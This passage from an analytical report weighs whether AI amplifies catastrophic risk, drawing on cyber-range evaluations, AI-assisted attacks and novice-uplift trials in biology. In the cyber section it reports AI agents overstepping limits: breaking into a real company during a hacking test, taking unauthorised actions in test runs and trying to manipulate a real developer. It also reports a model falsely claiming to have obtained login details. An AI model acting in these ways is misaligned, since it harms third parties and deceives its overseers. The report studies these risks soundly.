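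Skill and intent are probably related, which could make AI matter more or less than the simple calculation implies. Long training may screen out violent or unstable people, and it gives those who finish it a career to lose. AI would then add more danger, because it would give skills to people whom the training would have excluded. But the most determined people may already study hard or recruit experts, in which case AI would add less.

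The objection is also stronger for some harms than for others. FAS lists states, criminal groups and terrorists among those who might misuse AI, and their aims differ widely. Many people will commit a crime for money, and an attacker may do much more damage than intended, as when the NotPetya cyberattack spread far beyond its original target. Rare intent is therefore most reassuring where an attack offers no profit or military advantage and is unlikely to do more damage than intended.

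### Help for defenders

AI also helps the people who prevent and repair harm. Willis and colleagues expect that it could make people better at detecting and reducing other dangers, including pandemics and asteroids. If defenders gain more than attackers, the fourth premise is false and AI may reduce the risk overall.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, of which 10% succeed, and AI then doubles the number of attempts. If defenders use AI to cut the success rate to 4%, successful attacks fall from 10 to 8. If they cut it only to 6%, successful attacks rise to 12. Knowing that AI has doubled the number of attempts is therefore not enough to determine whether the offence–defence balance has moved towards attackers.

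Attackers may need only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. Attackers can also use an unreliable tool if failure has few consequences for them. But defenders can inspect their own systems, work together openly and buy the best tools legally, and one repair may protect everyone who uses the same product. None of these points alone determines the balance between attackers and defenders, which can change over time. A tool that finds weaknesses may help attackers for the first few months, then help defenders once they have repaired most of what it found.

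Average security can also improve while the least protected organisations become more vulnerable. A large bank can adopt a new defence within weeks, but a small clinic with no IT staff may face better-equipped attackers for years without it. If attackers can choose their targets, the clinic's defences matter more than the average level of defence.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends deliberately speeding up defensive uses of AI while keeping high-risk capabilities from spreading without safeguards, so that defenders have time to adapt. This head start helps only if defenders can act on it before attackers obtain a similar tool, and a developer that publishes a model's weights gives it up permanently.

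### Factors that depend on each other

FAS warns that the factors in the formula are not independent, although the formula makes it easy to change one and leave the others alone. Attackers adapt, defences move weaknesses from one place to another, and the results of one attack influence the next.

Suppose thieves make ten attempts a year on two warehouses, five on each:

| Warehouse | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Loss per success |
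|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | $1 million |
| B | 0.2 | $4 million |

An attempt on either costs the owner an average of $800,000, so the expected loss is $8 million a year. The owner then hires guards, who reduce the thieves' chance of success at A to 0.2. If the thieves carry on as before, the expected loss falls to $5 million. But A is now a poor target, and if the thieves make all ten attempts on B instead, the expected loss returns to $8 million.

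AI could link the factors in other ways. Kapoor and colleagues warn that products relying on the same AI model may all fail together. A flaw in that model would raise both vulnerability and consequence. They see this as a reason to publish model weights, since people could then adapt models in different ways. FAS says that poor oversight of a very capable system is a vulnerability that might allow the system itself to become a threat.

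These links make the formula unreliable for calculating a total, and FAS itself treats it as a rule of thumb. It is still useful as a checklist, because anyone who claims that AI increases a risk should be able to say which factor changes and how that affects the others.

### Feedback, repair and spread

Whether the amplification argument holds in a particular field depends heavily on how quickly attackers learn from failure. If a step has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would take less than two hours at one minute each, but more than eight years at one month each. AI can suggest the next attempt instantly, but the attacker still has to wait for the result of the last one.

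Failure must also have few consequences for the attacker. If every failed attempt carries a 5% chance of arrest, the chance of eventual success in the same example falls from 63% to about 17%. Amplification is therefore likely to be strongest where attempts are quick, inexpensive, private and easy to judge.

Defenders have bottlenecks too. Suppose someone discovers a flaw in a popular lock. Thieves need ten days to make a tool that exploits it. The manufacturer needs five days to design a replacement and another 15 to fit it in every building, so the buildings are exposed for ten days. If AI makes the thieves and the designers five times faster but doesn't help the people who fit the locks, the thieves are ready after two days and the last new lock is in place after 16, which leaves the buildings exposed for 14 days. The thieves gain more because AI speeds up all of their work but only the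 design part of the manufacturer's.

The scale of harm also depends on whether it spreads by itself. A burglar has to break into each house he robs, but a failure in a connected system can cause others without further effort from an attacker. If each failure causes an average of 0.8 others, a single failure leads to about five in total. If the average rises to 0.95, the total is about 20. Above one, failures can keep multiplying until nothing is left to affect or somebody stops them. A modest change in how harm spreads can therefore matter more than a large change in how often it starts. Willis and colleagues similarly expect that whether a disruption becomes a global catastrophe will depend more on the weaknesses and connections of social and economic systems than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

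FAS discusses two theories about whether people can stop such a chain. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory predicts serious accidents in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too fast for operators to intervene. High-reliability theory gives more reason for hope. It draws on aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where organisations have kept hazardous systems safe through constant monitoring, learning from mistakes, and letting the people closest to a problem halt the work. FAS doubts that these habits will transfer easily to AI, because they developed inside tightly controlled organisations. AI systems often span several companies and countries, and there may be nobody with the authority to halt them all.

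## AI and cyberattacks

If AI amplifies existing dangers, the effect should appear in hacking early on, because attempts to break into a computer are often quick, cheap and private, and it is often easy to tell whether they worked. Researchers also have the most evidence about hacking, from both simulated and real attacks.

### Which stages AI speeds up

A cyberattack usually has much the same stages as a burglary:

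1. The attacker chooses a target and studies it.
2. The attacker gets in, by deceiving somebody or by exploiting a flaw in the software.
3. The attacker moves from the first computer to more important ones.
4. The attacker steals data, demands a ransom, stops machinery or does some other harm.

In its assessment of the threat to 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, expected AI to help attackers mainly with studying targets and deceiving people. In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC expected the most significant development to be AI that finds flaws in software and works out how to exploit them. It was also almost certain that AI would help attackers use flaws that are already public, which means more attacks on systems whose owners have not installed the fixes. AI may also give those owners less time by shortening the gap between the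 publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

Most of the public evidence on the third stage comes from simulations. The fourth stage is harder to measure because the harm depends heavily on the victim. The same attack may disrupt a hospital with good backups for an afternoon and one without them for a month.

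### The 32-step network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model completed 16. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and expected a larger allowance to improve the results further.

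A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two cyber ranges in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the other range, "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder describes as a simulation of an industrial control system. The April version had failed on "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

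The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts could be due to chance, because the sample is small. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six of those nearly one time in five. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

Even a real doubling in completed long attacks may require only a small gain in reliability at each step. In a simplified model with 32 equally hard steps and no retries, a success rate of 96.3% per step gives a 30% chance of completing the attack, while a rate of 98.4% gives a 60% chance.

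### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI measures the trend with a separate set of shorter tasks that require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It calculates a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

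If the horizon starts at *H₀* and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

*H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)*

In November 2025, AISI estimated *D* at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and to about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

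One reason is that the test had become too easy. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI deliberately set the limit low to keep old and new models comparable, but this understates what the new ones can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

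The trend before Mythos Preview is fairly solid. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets 4.2 months from data on general software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. But a longer horizon does not lead directly to more damage, because the tasks cover only some of the skills an attacker needs and don't include anyone trying to stop the model.

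### What a range without defenders leaves out

The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and lacks defensive software that many real networks have. It also doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to.

Detection could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack, only about 19% of attempts would escape notice, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. That would reassure a single company more than a country, since an attacker with a hundred such targets would still expect about 12 successes.

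AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The NCSC helped to review its security, it runs automatic protection software, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives these results:

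| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models received a goal and nothing else. AISI says that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the new tests to last much longer, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. (TRT Haber gives 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 for GPT-6.2 Astra, perhaps because it describes the fastest run.)

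The cost may matter more than the technical achievement. At $168 a run, $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 attempts. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, however, and a real attacker would have to find a model that would not refuse the request. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter protections against dangerous requests.

Several other features made the test easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. Zero Energy had no security team, and its designers had to turn off one of its protections for technical reasons. Its software lacked the latest patches, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

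Other features of the test made it harder. Real networks contain old equipment and forgotten accounts, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of them. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Both points seem right. The test is good evidence about companies that rely on unmonitored automatic protection, but weak evidence about those that employ people to respond to attacks.

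### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI had already decided that its models were approaching this level. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy like Anthropic's, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help;
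- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses requests for advanced hacking help, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

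"Critical" therefore describes what the model can do without safeguards, and the risk to the public depends on how well those safeguards work. The rating does not mean that OpenAI expects a catastrophe. The Zero Energy test is a useful outside check because a government body with no model to sell found something close to the second criterion three months later. But the test was a simulation, so the result supports OpenAI's judgement without fully confirming it.

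### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attempts on about 30 organisations, a small number of which succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only at a few important decisions. If human labour were the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten attacks in the time one used to take. But Claude also produced false results, and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

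This was a case of skilled people doing more, and most of the later reports from Britain also concern speed and volume. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software built to test an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

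AI-assisted attacks can rise without an increase in the total number of attacks, because existing attackers may have started using AI. The total would help to show whether attacks have increased overall, but the NCSC's latest annual figures stop at the end of August 2026, just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks began. For that year, ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* lists 1,831 reported attacks, of which 337 needed the NCSC's support and 80 were nationally significant.

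Two days after the NCSC's warning, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion. It took online services down as a precaution and later confirmed an "attempt to gain unauthorized access" (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). Payments continued as normal, and the department brought in 600 extra staff for its telephone helplines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

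The evidence that AI played a part in the attack is weaker than the headlines imply. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer he said that the government was "confirming" it. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that his office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary automated tools are also fast.

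By 1 December the government had not said how the attackers got in, who they were, which agency had judged that AI was involved, or whether AI had helped human hackers or run the attack itself. The department had found no evidence that anyone took personal data, but some of the affected systems held it and the investigation was continuing. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that Canada made a similar claim on the same day about a breach of its export-permit system. Neither claim helps much in estimating the marginal risk from AI, because nobody has shown that either attack would have failed, or not happened, without it.

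AI systems have also attacked real targets without anyone asking them to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Later that month AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, with seven models. That is about 8% of runs, a high rate for something that should not happen at all, though the models had been instructed to hack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one model, running without its usual safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer.

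### Repairs and the open-weight lag

People on both sides of the offence–defence dispute agree that AI is good at finding security flaws, but they disagree about whether attackers or defenders can use the discoveries sooner.

The case that AI helps defenders is strong where they control the software and can examine it before release. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports an NCSC official as saying that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. In one AISI case study, AI found a weakness that an attacker could exploit only by combining five steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps once they saw them, but thought that a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. Every model the engineers tried found something worth repairing, so defenders may not need the most advanced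 one. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says that AI can also help to detect intruders and automate the response.

The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI reveals flaws faster than most organisations can fix them, according to The Record. Suppose an IT department can fix 50 flaws a month, and AI raises the number discovered from 40 a month to 80. The backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. If discoveries then fell to 20 a month because the old software had few flaws left, the department would need another year to catch up. AI could therefore make software safer in the long run but leave attackers more unpatched flaws to exploit during those two years.

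Some systems may never catch up. ITPro reports that energy companies still depend on old equipment that was never meant to be connected to the internet and can be difficult to repair or unable to run modern protections. CPO Magazine quotes an industry executive, discussing findings by Britain's National Audit Office, as saying that nearly a third of the British government's IT is "legacy". The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed in *Cyber chief* (2026). Haigh said his advice after the Zero Energy test was more urgent but not new. It includes disconnecting systems that don't need the internet and fixing flaws within hours rather than days.

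When companies restrict access to their best models, defenders get a head start. Its length depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, because their weights are published and users can remove their safeguards. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking skill. AISI found a shorter lag in 2026, but warned that this result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the 6-to-10-month lag still applied, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview's April 2026 abilities between October 2026 and February 2027.

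A head start of a few months leaves almost no time to fix control systems that are replaced every 20 years, though it is plenty for phones that update themselves overnight. It could end sooner if other companies build similar models or criminals gain access to restricted ones. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that OpenAI and the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group were already working on comparable tools, and predicts that the ability will spread.

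According to the RUSI commentary, if both sides had equally good tools for finding flaws, the advantage would go to whoever was better at the tasks people still do better than AI, such as recruiting an insider or attacking physical equipment through its computers. Small businesses could take some comfort from this, because skilled spies rarely attack them, but power companies could take much less.

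### From costly incidents to a catastrophe

Even a large number of cyberattacks may not add up to a catastrophe. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage. That exceeds the $1 billion property-damage threshold in California's SB 53 but is far below the $100 billion financial threshold that Saeri and colleagues gave their expert panel. If Britain's 80 nationally significant incidents had each cost $100 million, a hypothetical and probably high figure, the total would have been $8 billion.

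To do much more harm, an attack would have to hit many organisations at once, or stop something society cannot do without for long. Shared software is the most obvious way to reach many organisations. In autumn 2026, refrigerators at several British meat suppliers warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use. The reports do not mention AI, and the damage was limited, but the case shows how one weakness can affect many companies and spoil physical goods. AI could make such attacks more common if it helps attackers find flaws in widely used programs before the developers do.

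Losing electricity is more dangerous, because water pumps, hospitals and telephone networks depend on it. Many of these have emergency generators, so a blackout of a few hours is usually manageable, while one of several weeks might not be. The danger therefore depends largely on whether attackers can prevent recovery, for instance by damaging equipment that takes months to replace. Cooling Tower is relevant to whether attackers could break in, but it doesn't show how long a real power company would need to restart.

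Payment systems are similarly vulnerable. When the DWP's website went down, payments continued, which is probably why a serious incident did not become a national emergency. If payments had stopped too, millions of people might soon have been unable to buy food. Banks worry about the same dependence, and the RUSI commentary cites press reports of concern about Mythos Preview's possible effects on the global banking system.

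Cryptography could connect all of these. It is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that an instruction or a software update comes from its claimed sender. An attacker who broke a widely used method could impersonate banks and software companies, and defenders could no longer trust the updates they would normally use for repairs. The models that beat Zero Energy drew on knowledge of cryptography, but breaking a method that the whole internet relies on would be much harder.

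Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a botnet, a large collection of hijacked computers under one controller's command. A botnet is hard to switch off because disconnecting one computer leaves the others working. For the warning to come true, the botnet would have to take over new computers faster than their owners could clean them, survive while the world's security companies worked against it, and gain control of something whose loss people could not quickly repair.

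Existing tests cover only part of this chain. AISI's ranges measure attacks on one network at a time, without human defenders, and each success on Zero Energy took many hours. The time required is a weak obstacle, because attacks are likely to get faster and copies of a model can work in parallel. The lack of a coordinated response in these tests is a more serious gap in the evidence.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but probably not to change what attackers want. Ransomware criminals need victims who can pay, and most of them gain nothing from a collapsed economy. The NCSC nevertheless thinks it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. On the scale that British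 intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. One such attack on a single water company would fulfil the forecast, so the forecast provides little support for the botnet scenario.

For now, the NCSC's reading fits the incidents better. Nearly everything investigators have reported involves familiar weaknesses and faster attackers. But past incidents are a poor guide to what a model released last month could do, and the Hugging Face intrusion complicates any argument that relies on attackers' motives. Amodei's warning would be much more convincing if an AI system took over many separately run networks at once and kept control after their owners started to fight back.

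## Chatbots and the skills needed to misuse biology

The amplification argument is harder to make for biology than for hacking, because a failed experiment can waste weeks and someone has to carry out each new attempt by hand with real materials. How much chatbots could help an attacker therefore depends on how much of the difficulty is in knowing what to do rather than in doing it.

### The case that chatbots lower the skill barrier

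Amodei worries that AI could give people who want to commit mass killings the skills they now lack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He also thinks it could help experts do more damage.

Early sceptics replied that chatbots could only repeat what a search engine would find. This marginal-risk test is fair, but a search engine leaves much of the work to the user. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced AI system might sort good information from bad, answer questions as the work goes on, and pass on practical know-how that is otherwise hard to get. A cookbook explains how to bake bread, for example,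 but it can't look at a photograph of a flat loaf and suggest what went wrong.

Many security specialists find this convincing. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the lower barrier for less-skilled groups and states as the main threat. The 70% includes both people who think AI is already raising the risk and people who only expect it to, so we can't tell how many think today's chatbots are dangerous.

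### Hands-on skill, materials and organisation

Several scientists doubt that information was ever the main obstacle. The Romanian news site Digi24, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, cites three of them. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says that besides information, an attacker would need practical experience, biological materials, specialised equipment, and a way to test and produce the weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University says that past state weapons programmes relied heavily on experience that written instructions could not convey. Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich puts more weight on materials. He says that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb but would have nowhere to get the uranium.

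Pačesa's comparison somewhat understates the risk from biology, because hospitals and universities use much of the same equipment that an attacker would need. But a chatbot cannot supply materials, so controls such as screening orders for genetic material may still work even when the user has excellent advice.

The argument about experience is usually framed in terms of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down or teach. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think the term covers very different things. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been. Some is physical, like the feel of riding a bicycle. Some belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together. Organisation matters for this last kind, because a person working alone has no colleagues to fill the gaps.

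Jia and her colleagues at SecureBio also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of experience offers less protection than people assume. Their evidence includes the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022, and a competition in which 7,500 students a year engineer biological systems.

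These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But nearly all of those students had teachers, working equipment and classmates, and a degree takes years, so the figures are little evidence of how far someone could get alone with a chatbot. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* calls working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it, an essential skill that textbooks alone cannot teach. The two sides agree that this is difficult but disagree about how often an attacker would have to do it and whether AI could do it for them.

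### From exam questions to work on a computer

Researchers first tried to answer this with written tests, which are cheap and quick but very different from laboratory work. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which AI passed sooner than forecasters expected. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments. According to the Hindustan Times article, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55–61% without human help.

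However, experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask. In a separate exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent less than an hour asking chatbots for information that might help someone start a pandemic. Digi24 reports that they obtained some, but the researchers stressed that this did not mean the students could have used it.

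RAND's 2024 planning study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, also dates from this early period. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) groups it with the studies that tested people on writing plans and finding information. Such studies can't show how much AI helps with the practical work, because a plan that looks good on paper may fail in practice, and a poor one may improve once its author starts work.

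*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared beginners who had chatbots with beginners who had only the internet. The study used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% for the internet-only group and over 17% for the group with chatbots.

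Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The share of right answers rose about 3.5-fold. Both are large increases, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. But on a set of long-form virology questions, the AI group did no better, scoring 0.534 against 0.582 for the group without AI.

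On the adjusted figures, more than four in five of the AI group's answers were still wrong. The group scored 28% on the virology test, above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models scored alone. The comparison with the models is rough, since they may have been better than the ones the beginners used. Some of the information a model can provide seems to get lost when a beginner has to draw it out and decide whether to believe it.

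### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues then tested whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. The research non-profit Active Site ran their randomised controlled trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

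Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

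The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks:

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed a task on growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed it, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The two groups in the first row differ by one success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%, so the result is no evidence that chatbots make beginners perform worse. It is also weak evidence that chatbots don't help, because far fewer people succeeded than the team had planned for (about 19% without AI and 40% with it). At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

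The results for growing cells better support the view that AI helps. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. But the difference in the full group narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the clearer difference in the last row excludes everyone who missed too many sessions. One promising result among several tasks could also be luck. More broadly, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so chatbots seem to have helped people start and get further, even if they rarely helped them finish.

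The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the beginners with no AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although experts had expected this to depend on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. That fits SecureBio's claim that basic skills are within reach. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the whole core sequence, even though they worked in a fully equipped laboratory and had nothing else to arrange.

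### How to read an uplift of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. That range runs from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

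The uncertainty around the 1.42 estimate weighs against both alarm and dismissal. The range includes no effect at all, but a doubling is also well within it. Under the model, the probability that AI helps is about 85%, and a tenfold uplift from these chatbots is very unlikely. "No significant difference" means that the trial could not distinguish the effect from chance; it does not show that AI had no effect.

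A multiplier also means little without the baseline success rate. For the core sequence, the model's estimate of the multiplier was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by 1.32 gives a success rate of about 9%, though the data are compatible with rates from about 5% to 16%. Even at 16%, most beginners would still fail, but the successes could matter if many people tried.

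The estimate deserves less weight than a result from the planned analysis. The researchers built the model after the trial. It estimates that AI helped with the core sequence, even though the AI group did slightly worse there, because it also uses data from tasks where that group did better. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but it assumes that the tasks have something in common.

The trial also covered only the middle of the path from intending harm to causing a catastrophe. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. The result could therefore overstate or understate AI's contribution to the whole path, depending on how much AI helps with the missing parts. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" of mid-2025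 to compare with later trials, which seems the right use for it.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

Some participants may have failed because they had bad information, although the low success rates at first seemed to support the view that practice matters more than information. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told a magazine, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do something. The AI group's confidence in chatbots fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group increasingly believed that chatbots would have helped.

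In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND looked at this more closely by going through participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one core task. It began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could make entirely on a computer before any hands-on work.

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for this task. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the right one with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, but many people had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The 12 successes are 21% of those 56, so the hands-on step appeared to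 have stopped nearly four in five.

If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been less skilled in the lab, and Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the true rate could be as high as 41%. Even at that rate, more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. The transcripts therefore weaken the claim that tacit knowledge was the only barrier, but they do not show that it was unimportant.

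Rodriguez and colleagues' findings also give a specific reason to expect more from newer models. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handled badly worded questions much better. Better advice at this step would help even if the models could teach no hands-on skills. But beginners may still fail with better advice, and forecasters have already overestimated once how much it helps them succeed. Another trial, with current models and enough participants, could settle much of this.

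Real cases have not settled it either. Digi24 describes an alleged 2025 plot in India in which police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make a poison. It is unclear whether the AI's answers contributed to the plot.

### Five research projects in Anthropic's threat report

Skilled users raise a different problem. They can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and put the result to use, so a model that confuses a beginner may save them a great deal of time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons:

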